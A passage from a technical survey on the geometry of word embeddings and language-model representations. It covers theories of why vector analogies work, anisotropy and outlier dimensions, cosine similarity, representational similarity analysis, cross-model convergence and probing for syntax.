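The model therefore explains why short vectors can reproduce PMI, but the fit is loose, with an average error of 17% on Wikipedia. Scoring one candidate answer to an analogy involves six dot products. Arora and colleagues noted that errors of this size exceed the typical gap between the best and second-best answers, so they could in principle make the method fail.

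This does not happen, they argue, because an offset has only $d$ numbers but has to fit the ratios for all $n$ words in the vocabulary. Most of the error averages out, as it does when a straight line is fitted to thousands of scattered points. Under their conditions, the relative error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which would be about 0.07 for their vocabulary of 68,430 words and vectors of 300 numbers. This could also explain why short vectors often beat long ones on analogies. They think the usual explanation, that smaller models generalise better, doesn't apply because nothing in the training refers to analogies.

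The argument fills the second gap but not the first, because it assumes that the ratios match apart from noise. It also assumes that word vectors are spread evenly. If they are, $Z$ should be nearly the same for every topic. Arora and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random directions, and for most of them $Z$ was within 10% of the average. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which word2vec's vectors were not spread evenly. A later version of the model, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), allows topics to favour some directions over others.

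Another doubtful simplification is that each word has a single vector. Word2vec gives each word two, one for the word itself and one for when it appears as a neighbour of another word. With a single set of vectors, the PMI table would have to be positive semi-definite, meaning it could have no negative eigenvalues (explained below). Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained* that PMI tables from typical texts do have negative eigenvalues.

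### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales made no assumption about how word vectors spread. They began with pairs of words instead. Suppose that two words $a$ and $b$ occur independently of each other, both in the text as a whole and near any given neighbour $c$. Then the probabilities multiply,

$$\frac{p(c\mid a,b)}{p(c)}=\frac{p(c\mid a)}{p(c)}\cdot\frac{p(c\mid b)}{p(c)},$$

and taking logarithms shows that the PMI of $c$ with the pair is the sum of its PMIs with $a$ and with $b$. If the words found near "man" and "royal" together are the same as those found near "king", then king *paraphrases* the pair, and the vector for king is roughly man + royal.

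On this account, an analogy is a paraphrase of one pair of words by another. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" means that passages containing both "man" and "queen" have the same surrounding words as passages containing both "woman" and "king". It follows that, for the word vectors, man + queen ≈ woman + king, and subtracting man from both sides gives the familiar formula, queen ≈ king − man + woman.

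The independence assumption is false for words like these, so Allen and Hospedales kept the errors in the equation as explicit terms. One term measures how far the two pairs are from being paraphrases of each other. The others measure how statistically dependent the words within each pair are, and these can largely cancel if the dependence is similar in both pairs. In a small text, the total error for the king and queen analogy was smallest when the candidate answer was queen.

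One example is weak support, and Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence that the errors are small in practice. Allen and Hospedales also had to assume that compression preserves sums of vectors, which they did not show for word2vec. Their argument also depends heavily on defining an analogy as a paraphrase. The parallelogram follows from that definition, but why English contains so many paraphrases of this kind remains unexplained.

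### Conditions on distances

Ethayarajh and colleagues asked a narrower question: what must be true of the counts for a parallelogram to be exact? Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so they translated lengths into counts. They assumed that the factorisation is exact, that each neighbour vector is a scaled copy of the word's own vector, and that every word has the same chance $\rho$ of turning up in its own neighbourhood. The squared distance between two words then satisfies

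$$\lambda\,\|x-y\|^2 = 2\log\rho-\big[\text{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the scale factor. They call the quantity in brackets the *co-occurrence shifted PMI*. For an analogy to hold exactly, it must be the same for king and queen as for man and woman, and the same for king and man as for queen and woman. The four words must also lie in one plane.

They present these conditions as necessary and sufficient, but the conditions are not quite sufficient, because a quadrilateral that crosses itself like a bow tie can also be flat and have equal opposite sides. The conditions are still useful because they are testable. Across fourteen categories of analogy, the arithmetic was less accurate when the bracketed quantity varied more between word pairs (a correlation of −0.70). Countries and their currencies had the largest variation and by far the lowest accuracy. The PMI values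 for these pairs are also noisy, because the pairs occurred together a median of only 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for well-known capitals and their countries.

The assumptions hold only loosely. A word's frequency correlated at 0.83 with how often it occurs near itself, and the bracketed quantity (with its sign reversed) correlated at 0.50 with squared distance. Scaled copies also reintroduce the requirement that Allen and Hospedales found real PMI tables do not meet.

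### Words as lists of attributes

None of these accounts explains where the matching ratios come from. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from an assumption about words themselves. They took up an idea from psychology, that people can characterise a word by a list of features. Each word $i$ in their model is a list of $d$ attributes $\alpha_i^{(k)}$, such as royal or not and male or female, each equal to +1 or −1. Each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of every attribute are equally common, this means

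$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\Big(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}\Big).$$

Two words that agree on attribute $k$ occur together more often, by a factor of $1+s_k$, and two that disagree occur together less often, by a factor of $1-s_k$. King and queen differ only in gender, so in the ratio of their co-occurrences with any neighbouring word, every other factor cancels. The same is true of man and woman, so the two ratios match.

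Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each factor has only two possible values, so its logarithm equals a constant plus a multiple of $\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}$, and

$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=\delta+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)},\qquad \gamma_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

Apart from a constant $\delta$ that is the same for every pair of words, PMI is a dot product of attribute lists, with each attribute weighted by its own strength $\gamma_k$. Multiplying each attribute by $\sqrt{\gamma_k}$ therefore gives vectors whose ordinary dot products reproduce the table up to $\delta$.

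The smallest example has two attributes and four words. Let royalty have strength 0.64 and gender 0.16, whose square roots are 0.8 and 0.4, and count male as positive:

| Word | Vector | PMI with king | with queen | with man | with woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.48 | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| queen | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.48 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.48 |
| man | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.48 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
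| woman | (−0.8, −0.4) | −0.80 | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

King and queen share royalty but not gender, so their PMI is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. (The table leaves out $\delta$, which is about −0.20 here.) The arithmetic gives

$$\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}=(0.8+0.8-0.8,\;\;0.4-0.4-0.4)=(0.8,\,-0.4),$$

which is exactly queen.

We built these vectors from known attributes, but we can also recover them from the PMI table alone. An *eigenvector* of a table is a list of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. For example, multiplying the list (1, 1, −1, −1), which marks the royal words with 1, by the row for king gives 0.80 + 0.48 + 0.48 + 0.80 = 2.56. The other rows give 2.56, −2.56 and −2.56, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.56. The list (1, −1, 1, −1), which marks the male words with 1, is another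 eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.64. Scaling each list to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the two columns of coordinates, ±0.8 for royalty and ±0.4 for gender.

The word vectors of $K$ numbers that best approximate a PMI table of this kind, measured by squared error, use the $K$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With only the first eigenvector in this example, king and queen are both at 0.8, and man and woman are both at −0.8. The second eigenvector separates the male words from the female words, which makes the analogy possible. In the full model with $d$ attributes, the PMI table has at most $d+1$ eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. All of them are sums of attributes plus a constant, even when some attribute values are rarer than others, so analogies hold exactly whatever the strengths are.

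Korchinski and colleagues contrast this with the random-walk model. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the PMI table would have $d$ equal eigenvalues. For Wikipedia text, the eigenvalues vary widely, and the leading eigenvectors correspond to meanings related to the analogies.

### Why the logarithm matters

The same calculation goes wrong if we skip the logarithm and factorise the raw ratios. Write $r$ and $g$ for the two attributes of one word and $r'$ and $g'$ for those of another. Multiplying out the product gives

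$$(1+s_r rr')(1+s_g gg')=1+s_r\,rr'+s_g\,gg'+s_r s_g\,(rg)(r'g').$$

The last term behaves like an extra attribute, royalty times gender, which is +1 for king and woman and −1 for queen and man. On this attribute, king − man + woman is 1 − (−1) + 1 = 3, while queen is −1. With the strengths in the example ($s_r\approx0.56$ and $s_g\approx0.16$), the result is 1.20 from queen and 1.00 from king, so the arithmetic returns king.

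The extra attribute has the smallest eigenvalue of the four terms, so dropping it restores the exact parallelogram. With many attributes, dropping the smallest terms may not restore it, because the product of two strong attributes can have a larger eigenvalue than a single weak attribute and so enter the vectors first. In simulations with eight attributes, vectors from PMI solved every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions. Vectors from raw ratios got worse again as the dimension grew if the attributes' strengths varied widely. Korchinski and colleagues found that the logarithm also gave higher accuracy than raw ratios on Wikipedia text, and that the accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

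### Deleting the pairs

Word2vec can learn the analogy without passages in which king and queen, or man and woman, appear together. In a 2020 experiment, researchers removed the direct co-occurrences of such pairs from the training data, and the word vectors still formed parallelograms.

The attribute model predicts this result. A word's gender affects how often it occurs with every other word, so king's place on the gender axis hardly depends on how often it occurs with queen. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 cells in the PMI table. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so removing all such pairs changes 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. This can shift an eigenvalue by something on the order of $\sqrt{256}=16$, while the attributes' eigenvalues are on the order of 256. The effect of the deletion becomes negligible as the number of attributes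 grows. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia, setting the cells for each tested relation to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly.

For the same reason, the model still produces analogies when much of the table is missing or noisy. Real languages do not have a word for every combination of attributes, so one version with twelve attributes kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words. This removed about 98% of the table, and random noise was added to the rest. Analogies still worked well once the vectors had twelve dimensions. Much longer vectors did worse because the extra dimensions captured noise. This is a second possible reason why short vectors do well.

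The model's strongest assumption is that attributes are independent, which real words surely violate to some degree. Korchinski and colleagues themselves mention words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. The model also gives every pair that differs only in gender the same offset, here (0, 0.8), whereas the offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured were only loosely parallel. The differences between those offsets would have to come from noise, interactions or attributes that the pairs do not share.

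### The order of learning

The eigenvectors also answer a question that Levy and Goldberg left open. They identified the table that word2vec would reproduce if it had enough dimensions, but not which compressed version it learns when it doesn't. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a polynomial approximation, used one vector per word, and chose weights so that every pair of words counts equally. Training then amounts to fitting $WW^\top$ by least squares to the table

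$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

This is close to PMI when two words occur together about as often as chance predicts, but it is always finite. For king and throne in the small text above, it is 1.64 instead of 2.30, and for two words that never occur together, it is −2. The final vectors consist of the leading eigenvectors of this table, up to a rotation, which preserves parallelograms.

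Starting from very small vectors, training learns the eigenvectors one after another, the strongest first. The component with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ stays near its small starting size $s_k^2(0)$ and then rises along an S-shaped curve to $\lambda_k$, at a time of about

$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2(0)} .$$

With a starting size of 0.0001 for both components, the formula predicts that the royalty component of the four-word table is learned at time 4.0 and the gender component at time 13.7. Between those times, the vectors distinguish royals from commoners but not kings from queens, so king − man + woman equals the vector that king and queen share.

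Karkada and colleagues trained ordinary word2vec and their simplified version of it on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The two learned in similar steps, ended with similar vectors and scored similarly on standard tests, which supports the simplifications. The strongest components corresponded to broad topics. However, models don't always learn the components one after another. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also finds concepts among the principal components in a simplified model of next-token prediction, but with a suitably weighted training objective, that model learns all the components at the same time.

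### Context, word order and depth

A table of pair counts discards most of what a sentence contains. If the window covers the whole sentence, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" add the same counts to the table. The derivations above also don't describe how a transformer's layers adapt a word's vector to its context.

Pair counts may still shape part of what large models learn. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the theory from binary attributes to continuous ones, such as the time of year, and found that its predictions also fit hidden states in large language models. They cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, so later learning could build on a geometry that the counts have already set. The fit makes this plausible,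 but it does not show that a deep network arrives at that geometry the way word2vec does.

Analogies can also come from structure that pair counts miss. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests networks trained on short sequences of digits, using sums such as

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle-\langle 3\,1\,0\rangle+\langle 3\,5\,0\rangle\approx\langle 2\,5\,7\rangle .$$

The nearest vector belonged to the correct sequence 99.2% of the time. The paper explains this by treating each sequence as a set of roles (the positions) and fillers (the digits). The sequence's vector is the sum of one term for each digit in its position. The terms for 3 in first place and 0 in last place then cancel, much as shared attributes do for words. But these terms depend on order, so 2 1 7 and 7 1 2 have different vectors even though they contain the same digits.

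## What distances between concepts measure, 2018 to 2026

In word2vec, the distance between dog and cat is a single number because it gives each word one vector. BERT and ELMo, which reads a sentence with recurrent networks in both directions, appeared in 2018. GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer that predicts the next token, followed in 2019. In these models, each occurrence of a word has its own hidden states, so the distance between dog and cat depends on the sentences and the layer. Two occurrences of dog can also be some distance apart.

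Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors differ between sentences. Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the hidden states of one word in $n$ different sentences, all from the same layer. The word's *self-similarity* is their average cosine:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(h_j,h_k).$$

A self-similarity of 1 means that context has no effect on the direction of a word's vector. Lower values are hard to interpret without a baseline. If random pairs of words had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that occurrences of the same word are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen words in the same layer.

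The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to zero. Words like "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values, although they are hardly ambiguous. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seems to matter more than its number of senses.

The average cosine similarity between random words in GPT-2 was surprisingly high, at about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rising to nearly 1 in the last layer, where the vectors for almost any two tokens point in nearly the same direction.

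Ethayarajh also reported that, after a similar adjustment, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states. For vectors of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.6, the shared direction accounts for at least 60% of their squared length, yet the unadjusted figure for GPT-2 was only about 30%. The measure therefore probably describes variation around each word's average vector. If so, the low figure doesn't show that the average would be a poor substitute for the hidden states.

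### A shared component

*Anisotropy* is the tendency of vectors to crowd into a narrow cone. One shared component is enough to cause it. Take the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The first is at right angles to the second and directly opposite the third, so the cosines are 0 and −1. Now add 10 to the last coordinate of each:

$$\cos\big((1,0,10),(0,1,10)\big)=\frac{100}{101}\approx0.990,\qquad \cos\big((1,0,10),(-1,0,10)\big)=\frac{99}{101}\approx0.980 .$$

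All three vectors now look nearly identical, although the straight-line distances between them have not changed. Removing the shared 10 restores the original angles.

Word vectors without context have a milder form of the problem. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined several sets of these vectors, including word2vec and GloVe, and found that the average of all the vectors was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. After they subtracted this average, much of what remained lay along about ten directions in the 300-dimensional space. A word's position along the strongest of these directions depended heavily on how common the word is.

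Their correction removes both. If $\mu$ is the average vector and $u_1,\dots,u_D$ are the first principal components, each word vector $v$ becomes

$$v'=(v-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(v-\mu)\big)\,u_i ,$$

with $D$ equal to about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. This is the reverse of the usual practice, which keeps the strongest components and discards the weakest.

Mu and Viswanath checked the result with $Z$, a quantity from the random-walk model that should be about equal in all directions if word vectors are evenly spread. The ratio of its smallest to its largest value rose from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe and from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec. Arora and colleagues had found $Z$ nearly constant, but they tested random directions, which in 300 dimensions are rarely close to the few dominant ones.

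The correction also brought cosines slightly closer to human judgements. On SimLex-999, which contains 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity, the rank correlation between GloVe's cosines and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.45. On a set of rare words it rose from 0.46 to 0.52, though on one small older set it fell from 0.77 to 0.74. Analogy scores improved by only 0.4%, as expected, because subtracting one word vector from another already cancels whatever they share.

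### Outlier dimensions

Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy might be inherent in adapting vectors to their context, because it was stronger in deeper layers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a narrower source. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using BERT, GPT-2 and two other transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet. They then removed the dimension with the largest contribution and tested how well the new cosines predicted the old ones:

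| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Variance in cosine explained after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 56.6% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 81.9% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |

In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate out of 768 largely determined which tokens looked similar. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates did, and removing them reduced the last figure to 23%. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, the average cosine of random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Self-similarity was then high in all layers, so these few coordinates had caused much of its apparent collapse in GPT-2.

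The distortion falls on single coordinates, which is odd because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle. One proposed cause is layer normalisation, a rescaling step with a separate scale factor for each coordinate. Other researchers have pointed to token frequency and the vectors that encode a token's position. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input.

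Subtracting the average is not always enough, because some of these dimensions also vary a lot. *Standardisation* subtracts the average and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates count equally. It brought cosines closer to human similarity ratings in almost every layer. Earlier work had found that the last layers matched human ratings poorly, but after standardisation they did about as well as the middle layers.

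Timkey and van Schijndel also set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine barely affected the predictions. Two hidden states can therefore look close or far apart because of dimensions the model hardly uses. Standardisation does not solve this, since it gives every dimension equal weight whether or not the model uses it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple way to check when cosine is reliable for a given model.

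### When the angle is arbitrary

Cosine similarity can fail even without outliers. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommendation systems, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item, such as a film. The dot product of the two predicts whether the user will like the item. If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, the predicted scores for a user with the vector (2, 1) are 3 and 1.

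If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), the user becomes (2/3, 1), and the scores are still 3 and 1. But the cosine between the films changes from 0 to 0.8. Rescaling the other way makes it −0.8. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to decide which cosine is right.

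Whether this rescaling matters depends on the training objective, which in most cases includes a penalty on large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is equally good and the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged. Steck and colleagues point out that even unique cosines are not necessarily a good measure of similarity in meaning.

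Word2vec's objective also depends only on dot products between two sets of vectors, so the same freedom exists there in principle. Language models compute their output scores as dot products too, which raises the question of which inner product to use, a central one in later work on directions. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, shows that the ambiguity disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then $2-2\cos$, so angles and distances rank neighbours identically. This is compatible with their criticism, since they also recommended training on cosine if one intends to use it.

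### Comparing whole tables of distances

A cosine of 0.6 between two words means little by itself, because it could be typical of random pairs. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing two systems across a whole set of items. Researchers compute the distance between every pair of items in each system, then correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank.

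Suppose the distances in one model are 0.2 for dog and cat, 0.8 for cat and car, and 0.9 for dog and car. If the distances for the same pairs in another model are 5, 28 and 30, the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. The two models can have different numbers of dimensions, and a person's similarity ratings can replace the distances from one of them.

Researchers have long used human ratings of word pairs to test what distances between word vectors measure, but the result depends on the question raters answer. SimLex-999 separates similarity from association, so coffee and cup should score low. Unmodified GloVe vectors reached 0.41 on SimLex-999 and 0.80 on MEN, whose raters judged how related two words are. Closeness between GloVe vectors therefore reflects association better than similarity.

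Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used SimLex-999 and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. They prompted language models with a few descriptions paired with words, took the resulting vectors for 1,854 objects, and compared the models' choices with over 450,000 human judgements. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, cite this work as evidence that a few examples in the prompt bring out human-like structure.

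RSA can also compare ratings instead of hidden states. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares how people and five language models rate 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with ratings of sentences, and compares random halves of the human participants to find the highest agreement one could expect. The models' ratings are text they write, so their internal vectors could be arranged differently even when the ratings agree with people's.

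Any distance may also be limited in how well it can match human judgement. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements break the mathematical rules for distances. Tversky found, for example, that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, whereas distances and cosines are the same in both directions.

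### Are models converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, their tables of similarities approach a common table that reflects the statistics of the world. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real objects on a cave wall. In the analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow.

Their main measure looks only at nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, it finds the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counts how many belong to the same items. If $N_a(i)$ and $N_b(i)$ are the two sets of $k$ neighbours for item $i$, the score is

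$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_a(i)\cap N_b(i)|}{k}.$$

Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence, including that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. They also give a mathematical argument based on PMI, which assumes that every event has exactly one image and one caption. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so the PMI tables for images and text are identical. A model trained like word2vec would therefore learn the same dot products from either, up to a constant. Real images and captions don't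 match one to one, and they themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations have no real similarity. One such score is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). It subtracts each model's average vector, makes a table of the dot products between the items' vectors in each model, and takes the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists. With 1,024 items and thousands of dimensions, even unrelated random vectors get a positive CKA. Deeper models also have an advantage because they have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match.

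To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions 200 times, recomputed the best score each time, and set the zero point at the score that shuffled data exceeds only 5% of the time. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models place the same items close together but at different distances. A correlation of 0.45 still supports a general convergence, but more weakly.

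Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the comparison of neighbours. Comparing ten neighbours among 1,024 items is a coarse test, because a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles to match. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for the vision model, but captions about the same make for the language model. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models do share broad categories. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, continued to agree in the larger collections.

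Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability levelled off in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to poor captions. For 21 language models, the correlation between exam scores and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models shared over 30% of their neighbours, while pairs of the same kind of model shared about 50%. Better captions therefore restore the trend, but these tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they do not resolve the objection about fine detail.

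Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist at any scale. The evidence so far supports the view that representations of images and text share broad categories, and that models of the same kind agree more closely with each other.

### Context as displacement

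Hu and colleagues treat a concept as the cloud of hidden states that a word has in different contexts, whereas most of these comparisons give each item one fixed position. The idea comes from neuroscience, and Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) had already applied it to Llama 3 in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*. Hu and colleagues ask whether context moves concepts in the same way in different models. They tested 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters from six families (Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia). None had been further trained to act as an assistant.

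The researchers first compared the positions of words across models, using 40 words in 100 Wikipedia passages each and about 300 words in six short prompts. For most pairs of models, CKA at corresponding depths was above 0.7, both for occurrences of one word and for different words in the same prompt. Agreement was much lower when they scrambled the prompts or compared the models with word2vec and GloVe, so the language models share more than the geometry of words without context.

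For the movements, they used about 1,000 words. One prompt was neutral ("Thinking of the following concept:" and then the word), and five others directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general knowledge. If $h(w,\tau)$ is the hidden state of word $w$ in prompt $\tau$, and $\tau_0$ is the neutral prompt, the *displacement* is

$$\phi(w,\tau)=h(w,\tau)-h(w,\tau_0).$$

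These displacements pointed in many directions, and the first principal component accounted for only 7 to 15% of their variance, so a prompt did not simply add the same vector to every word. The differences were partly systematic. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 across four models and three depths. Words in dense regions of word2vec's space moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32.

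These effects are modest, since a correlation of −0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance. The density measure is also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues define it through a word's average cosine with other words. Over a whole vocabulary, that average is the dot product of the word's unit vector with the average unit vector, and the average unit vector is close to the shared component Mu and Viswanath recommended removing. Density may therefore partly reflect something other than meaning.

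To test whether the pattern of movement carries over from one model to another, they predicted displacements in three models (from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families) with the help of Qwen2.5-7B. They set aside a fifth of the words. For each of these words $w$, they calculated the cosine $s_j$ between its displacement in Qwen and that of every remaining word $w_j$. They then used these cosines to weight the displacements $\phi'$ in the target model:

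$$\hat\phi'(w)=\frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi'(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

If "violin" moves much like "cello" in Qwen, the prediction for "violin" in Llama relies heavily on how "cello" moves in Llama. Only the pattern of which words move alike is carried from one model to the other, not any vectors.

The predictions captured part of the size and direction of the true displacements, even after the average movement shared by all words was subtracted. With shuffled weights or random vectors, the match between predicted and true displacements was close to zero. A companion abstract, *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models*, adds that predictions got worse when the researchers removed the shared structure.

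More capable models also moved concepts in more similar ways. Similarity to the largest Qwen model, measured by CKA on the displacements, correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only at 0.31 with model size. The comparison covers 16 models, five of them smaller versions of that Qwen model, so similar training data may explain part of the result.

Hu and colleagues suggest that steering a model with one fixed vector is a useful approximation that leaves out the part of the movement specific to each word. They changed the prompts and observed the hidden states, so their experiments do not show how much that part affects the model's output.

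## What a successful probe shows, 2018 to 2022

Cosines and distances compare whole hidden states, so they reflect everything a state encodes, including the word, its position and its grammar, and a few outlier coordinates can dominate the result. To study one property, such as whether a word is a noun, a researcher has to isolate the part of the state relevant to it. Training a probe does this, because the probe can learn to ignore everything else.

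*Edge probing*, the method used in *What do you learn from context?* (2019), restricts the probe's input. To classify the grammatical relation between "I" and "sure" in "I am not sure how reliable that is", the probe receives only the hidden states of those two words. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those states.

### The order of BERT's layers

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied eight such tasks to the 24 layers of BERT's larger version. For each task they trained a series of probes. The first saw only the embeddings, and each later probe saw a weighted average of one more layer and all those below it. If layer $\ell$ raises the score by $\Delta_\ell$, the average layer at which the task gets solved is

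$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}.$$

For example, if the first three layers add 6, 3 and 1 points and the rest add none, the average layer, weighted by points added, is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5.

These averages followed the order of steps in older language-processing programs: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, though no single layer held all the useful information.

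The order holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. They switched to the sports team only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked. The location of a skill also depends on the measure. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes with access to every layer put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the early layers settle many easy cases because shallow clues are enough for them.

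### Parse trees as distances

The grammar of a sentence is a structure, not a single label like a part of speech. In a *dependency tree*, every word except one attaches to another word, called its head. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence. The distances between words determine the tree, because two words are linked when the distance between them is 1.

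Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states encode these distances. Their *structural probe* is a matrix $B$ that transforms every hidden state, after which the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them:

$$(h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j)\;\approx\;\text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j .$$

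This amounts to choosing a new inner product, given by $B^\top B$, for the original space.

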